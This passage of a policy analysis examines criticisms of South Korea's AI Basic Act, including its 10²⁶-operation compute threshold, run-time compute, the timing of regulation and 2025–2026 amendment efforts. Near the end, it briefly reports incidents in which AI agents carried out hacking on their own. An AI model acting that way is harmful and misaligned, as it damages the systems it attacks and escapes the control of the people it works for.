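The first of Park's two criticisms of the safety rules is that the ministry's safety guideline is broad and ambiguous. He gives no examples, and elsewhere in the article he describes its requirements as rigorous and aimed at specific risks. The ministry's draft notice on safety was reasonably clear about the tasks involved. According to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the notice covered identifying, assessing and reducing risks, managing incidents and reporting within set times. A company could still be unsure how much of each is enough, which may be what Park means.

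His other criticism is that the threshold ignores the computation a system uses after training, when it works on a task. A model that reasons at length or tries several solutions can do better than its training compute would suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute found evidence for this in *More compute, more capability* (2026). Raising the limits on how much compute AI agents could use on a task changed both their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

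The finding supports Park's premise but doesn't provide a better threshold. Training compute is a single total that a developer knows before release, whereas run-time compute varies with every task, and the customer often decides how much to pay for. Park says only that the threshold "needs to be reconsidered".

He is the main SNU critic of both articles. Do Hyun Park, Cho and Lim finished *A Tough Balancing Act* before the ministry set the threshold, and Heejin Kim complained about weak enforcement of the Act in general.

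According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that the American company Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. These models fail the first condition of Article 32, so they fall outside it however great their risks. Kaplan, who also worked out the rule of thumb above and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, which is a reason to treat the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 with caution.

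The Decree counts cumulative compute, so it matters whether Anthropic's figure includes every stage of training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts at tasks. A reply to the post points out that the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding 10²⁶. The threshold may therefore apply to some of the company's strongest systems, but it does not cover others that were at the frontier when released.

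Kaplan's explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Park doubts the threshold for a different reason, because run-time compute makes a system more capable after training has ended.

The government could lower the threshold by revising the Decree, and the other two conditions would help to keep older and less risky systems outside the safety duty. A lower threshold would make up for better algorithms for a time, but the government would have to keep reducing it as methods improved. It would also do little about run-time compute.

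Kaplan's article examines another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that AI companies set common limits based partly on it. Unlike a compute count, loss would reflect improvements in pretraining methods. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, and Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Korea therefore has no ready replacement for its compute threshold.

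The threshold has not changed. In September 2026, 윤's news report *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026) still gave 10²⁶ and the same three conditions. The Decree amendments planned for July dealt with other matters, including vulnerable groups and public procurement, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

Article 32 contains no procedure for designating systems. Operators have to work out whether their systems qualify, and there seems to be no public list of those that do. According to 안, Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and colleagues introduced a bill on 3 August 2026 that would let the state designate models posing serious risks to national security or public safety. If officials could designate a model for its risks alone, they could cover one trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

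## Whether Korea regulated too soon, and how the Act is being revised

Critics who say Korea regulated AI too soon make at least three complaints: that lawmakers acted before anyone understood the risks, that companies had no final rules to prepare for, and that other countries were slowing down. Park instead objects mainly to the kind of law Korea chose.

### Did lawmakers understand the risks?

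Ten days before the Act took effect, Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a growing view that debate on amendments should start at once, because lawmakers wrote the Act before they fully understood how fast the technology was developing and how each industry would use it. ITIF also argues that the regulatory part misdiagnoses AI's risks and that the Act's definition of AI is too broad. The agenda for revising the Act gives the complaint about timing some support. According to 이, it now includes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) and physical AI, such as robots. The Act has no separate rules for either.

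In *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, Mok (2026) compares the Act with earlier Korean laws that went wrong. A 2009 amendment made websites and game operators register their users' real names. Hackers broke into many of the databases holding this information in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012. In 2020 the Assembly threatened people responsible for data breaches with up to two years in prison, and by 2023 it had largely replaced this with smaller fines and corrective measures.

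The comparison with the real-name rule is loose. That rule did harm by forcing companies to collect the data that hackers then stole. The AI Basic Act bans nothing and its fines are small, so its mistakes should do less harm and be easier to undo.

The best objection to waiting is that some of the harms are already here. Deepfakes can already deceive voters, and a lender's software can already reject people without explanation. At a policy debate on 30 November 2026, the Seoul prosecutor Shin Hye-jin called for laws on the duties and liability of AI designers. According to iNews24, Shin expected ministries to spend years negotiating while victims of AI crime went unprotected, and said that even next year would be too late. The complaint about unknown risks is therefore stronger against the high-impact duties, which the ministry says cover few current uses, than against the labelling rules.

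### Did companies have time to prepare?

The evidence for this complaint is stronger. Mok cites a Startup Alliance survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, in which 98% had no system for complying with the Act and nearly half said they were unfamiliar with its details. The ministry may also take 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to confirm whether a product is high-impact. Park adds that the ministry openly treats its guideline on impact assessments as provisional and plans to revise it once the EU publishes its own template.

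The AI strategy council accepted the complaint. Its national AI Action Plan states that developers should have had enough time between the final rules and the Act taking effect to invest in trust and safety.

Companies knew, however, that the law was coming. When the Assembly passed the Act, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced that the Act would apply after a year, and drafts of the detailed rules were public for four months. The Startup Alliance published its survey on 3 December 2025, seven weeks before the final rules, so the result partly reflects how late the ministry was in finalizing them. Many start-ups also had little to build, because a company with an ordinary chatbot mainly needed to add a notice and labels.

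The ministry responded mainly by suspending fines and most investigations for one year while companies learn the rules. But the duties have applied since January 2026, so a business customer could still demand proof of compliance.

It also does not make the rules clearer. The newspaper Busan Ilbo reported that in late October 2026 a leading business federation asked for 19 changes to the Act and complained that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI for customers. This complaint is hard to reconcile with the ministry's view that such companies are users, not operators. Nine months of experience had not removed the confusion, so a later start might not have removed it either, though clearer drafting might have.

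### Were other countries slowing down?

Park dates the change in international mood to around 2025. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January of that year. The US government tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and in December President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Colorado postponed its own AI law by five months. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

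The EU then delayed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, but left its transparency duties on schedule, as 이광욱, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, explained in an August column.

| Rules | Korea | EU, as first planned | EU, after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact or high-risk AI, such as hiring tools | 22 January 2026 | August 2026 | December 2027 |
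| Disclosing AI use and marking output | 22 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

Korea's rules for hiring tools started almost two years before the EU's, and its transparency rules started about six months before. Korea will not normally fine anyone before 2027.

Park's description of a global trend is selective, and his own footnotes contain the counter-examples. Italy's AI law took effect in October 2025 and Vietnam's in March 2026, while Peru's detailed AI regulation started on the same day as the Korean Act. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state laws. The EU has moved a date but kept the duties. Park's argument still supports the narrower claim that regulating first has disadvantages. A country that goes first can't learn from others' mistakes, and Korean companies must adapt again if foreign rules turn out differently.

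### The failed attempt at delay

On 17 April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly's science committee, and 13 other lawmakers introduced a bill to postpone enforcement for three years, but the committee did not support it. On 2 July the ministry denied reports that it had decided on a postponement. In September the National Human Rights Commission wrote to the Assembly's Speaker. According to the title of its statement, the Commission wanted any delay to the regulatory provisions to be reviewed carefully. Park describes this as an objection to delay, in line with the Commission's general support for stronger safeguards.

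A three-year delay would have moved the start to January 2029, more than a year after the EU's new date. Three years is a long time to leave people without protection if the only problem was that guidelines arrived late. A delay of six months or a year would have been a better response to that complaint.

The AI strategy council also considered deferring the Act. According to its Action Plan, practical constraints, including the need to consult the Assembly, led it to choose letting the Act take effect and amending it afterwards, which it called a second-best approach.

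### Timing or form

Postponement would not have met Park's central criticism. If the Act protects the wrong people, it would still protect the wrong people in 2029.

In *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, he argues against horizontal regulation, building on his 2021 objection to mismatched duties. He adds that the harm AI does in each field is hard to separate from harms the field's existing law already covers, so a common set of duties tends to repeat what regulators already require.

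His 2026 article adds that Korea, as a single national market, has no need for the common rules the EU required so that products could move freely among its member states. He also names Britain, Japan, India and Singapore among the countries whose governments chose the other approach. Singapore's AI strategy contrasts AI that makes a video game more enjoyable with AI that helps managers choose job candidates, two uses that need different controls.

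The usual reply is that sectoral law leaves gaps. An AI agent that books travel, pays bills and sends messages falls under several regulators, while a companion chatbot may not clearly fall under any. iNews24 reports that Kwon Eun-jung, a law professor at Gachon University, told the 30 November debate that continuing to legislate piecemeal could protect people poorly and add to companies' burdens. Kwon leads the research group preparing a separate AI user protection law for the Korea Media and Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator. As outlined, the law would restrict chatbot designs that foster emotional dependence and require agents to get the user's confirmation before important actions.

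Park would be wary of that regulator. He notes that it has already issued a guideline applying telecoms law broadly to AI services. He also recalls that in 2023 the Supreme Court cancelled the regulator's sanctions on Facebook for rerouting Korean traffic, because the rerouting was not the kind of harm to users that telecoms law prohibits. He thinks existing consumer law should come first, but the example also counts against this proposal, since regulators who adapt old laws to AI may stretch them too far.

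The two models can be combined. Switzerland plans sector-specific changes but keeps general rules for areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection, and Park also looks for a balance between the approaches in the 2026 article. The practical question is how much a law covering all sectors should contain. It could define each party's responsibilities along the supply chain and provide a fallback where no regulator has authority, leaving technical duties to each sector.

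### Why the ministry chose this law

Park attributes the choice to the ministry's desire to pass a law quickly and to gain authority over AI before other ministries claimed it. As evidence of the desire for speed, he cites public statements by two science ministers. In May 2024 Lee Jong-ho warned that the opportunity would be lost if the Assembly did not act that month, and in December his successor, Yoo Sang-im, pressed for quick passage for the country's sake. Park allows that the ministry was not acting only out of self-interest, since Korean media and voters tend to condemn the government when an accident happens and no law was in place to punish it.

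Park's evidence on authority is more indirect. The government gave AI policy to the part of the ministry that descends from the old telecoms regulator, which had extended its reach from the post to telephone networks, internet services and digital platforms. Park calls the choice of a horizontal law "undeniably" a result of bureaucratic self-interest. The history makes this plausible but does not prove it, and the ministry's later conduct is evidence against it. After the Act passed, the ministry interpreted it to exclude companies that use AI in their own work, which gave up power over most of the economy.

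In March 2025 a senior ministry official told Asia Business Daily that the fast-growing technology urgently needed a basic law, so the ministry had decided to enact the Act first and supplement it later. In January 2026 the ministry described the Act as focused on promoting industry, with only the minimum necessary regulation. Park and the ministry thus agree that speed took priority over completeness, but disagree about whether a wish for more power motivated the choice of model.

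### From the association's draft to Item 34

Experts began work on amendments two months after the vote. The Korean Association for AI and Law set up its amendment committee on 25 February 2025 and divided it into five subcommittees, Asia Business Daily reports. The subcommittees' subjects included the Act's scope and duties, investigations and sanctions, and special provisions to support innovation. Park's subcommittee was the second, and he calls its draft the prototype for Item 34 of the AI Action Plan.

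Item 34 contains the AI strategy council's request to the science ministry. As Park translates it, the text praises the Act's promotional provisions but finds that its regulatory ones "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". It asks the ministry to:

- overhaul the Enforcement Decree and the other rules below the Act;
- amend the Act where lower-level rules can't solve the problem, including by replacing "user" with "affected person";
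- keep consulting developers and the public as it does so.

It also warns that separate AI bills from individual ministries could conflict with existing law or duplicate it.

The dates complicate Park's claim of influence. The association published its proposal in December 2025, but the council had prepared its draft plan by November, according to the plan's official summary. Any influence must have come through an earlier, unpublished version. Park belonged to both bodies and was well placed to share such a version with the council. But the council's eight divisions and six task forces held around a hundred meetings on the whole plan in three months, so many others could have contributed.

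No source independent of Park confirms the link. Readers of Korean can partly check it, because he identifies the nine pages of the association's proposal that contain his subcommittee's draft. Close similarities in wording would support his account. A shared interest in deployers or affected people would be weak evidence, because civic groups and an industry association had asked for changes on the same points.

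### The revision in 2026

The Assembly has amended the Act once. The Korea Legislation Research Institute dates the amending law to 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. An amendment and a revised Decree came into force on 21 July 2026. They require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, support groups who have difficulty using AI, and create a procedure for confirming that a product counts as AI for public procurement. Park's criticisms refer to the text as amended in January, so that law did not resolve them.

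The ministry began work on the disputed duties in late March, when it formed a 50-person study group. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* describes the group as a formal forum for industry, academia and civil society. Each has its own division, and the divisions bring their conclusions to a joint meeting. ZDNet Korea's headline of 27 March listed deployers, deepfakes and safety among the subjects under review, which matches much of Park's agenda.

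In September a smaller drafting group started turning the discussions into legal text. Its members include the division heads and specialists who examine the Act article by article. An official at the National Information Society Agency, which runs the work, told 이 that the group might write two or more versions of an article where opinions were sharply divided. This would make the disagreement clear but leave the hardest choices to the ministry or the Assembly. The ministry planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter of 2026.

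Lawmakers did not wait. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, and seven had reached the science committee by 7 August, according to 안. Besides the bills on labels and high-risk models, they include:

- a bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party requiring operators to set limits on an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems;
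- a bill from Chae Hyun-il of the same party requiring security reviews before public bodies use AI;
- a bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party extending the high-impact class to AI that assigns work or manages staff.

These are individual lawmakers' proposals. News reports up to the end of November mention no government bill based on the drafting group's work.

The role of SNU scholars in this stage is hard to trace. Park helped shape the agenda, but 이 names no members of the study or drafting groups, so it is unclear whether he is helping to write the text. ZDNet Korea reported that another SNU professor, Lee Jung-soo, joined a panel on enforcing the Act and regulating new technologies at a seminar in June. Two academic societies organised the seminar, which was not part of the ministry's review.

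### The November framework and the AI incidents

On 6 November 2026 the AI strategy council adopted a framework for all AI legislation. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that lawmakers had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. The Basic Act applies across sectors, but it has evidently not stopped demand for separate AI laws.

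박 (2026), in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*, lists the AI strategy council's four principles for legislation. The first is to build on the AI Basic Act, so ministries should amend it or another existing law before proposing a new one, though the council left room for a separate law on matters such as data centres. The second is to fill the gap on defence and national security, which the Act does not cover and for which the council made an exception. The third is to make regulation predictable for companies by clarifying existing duties before adding new ones. The fourth is to respond at once to harm, and the council would support rapid legislation if misuse of AI posed a real danger to life, safety or fundamental rights that existing law could not handle.

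The framework addresses Item 34's warning about overlapping bills, but it does not adopt Park's preferred form of regulation, because the horizontal Act remains central. It guides ministries, whose compliance the council will monitor, but individual lawmakers can still introduce any bills they like. The proposed user protection law is an early test of the framework. Its outline, which appeared 24 days later, proposes a new statute that would take priority over existing laws on protecting AI users and include provisions to prevent duplicate duties. A lawyer for Wrtn Technologies said at the debate that rules should be merged and tidied up instead of multiplied.

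The AI incidents of 2026 have widened the Korean debate without clearly changing its direction. iNews24 links calls for a criminal-law response to cases in which AI agents carried out hacking on their own. Kim Sung-won's August bill on high-risk models cites national security threats that more capable models have made real, and 윤's September news report re-examined the Act in light of American calls to slow AI development. The council has also planned a task force on cyber resilience and another on superintelligence, which must identify ten additions to the AI Action Plan by June 2027. At the same meeting, however, the council still put clarifying companies' duties ahead of adding to them.

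The suspension of fines could end as early as January 2027. If the Assembly has not amended the Act by then, the ministry will have to extend the suspension or begin fining companies under provisions that its drafting group is rewriting.
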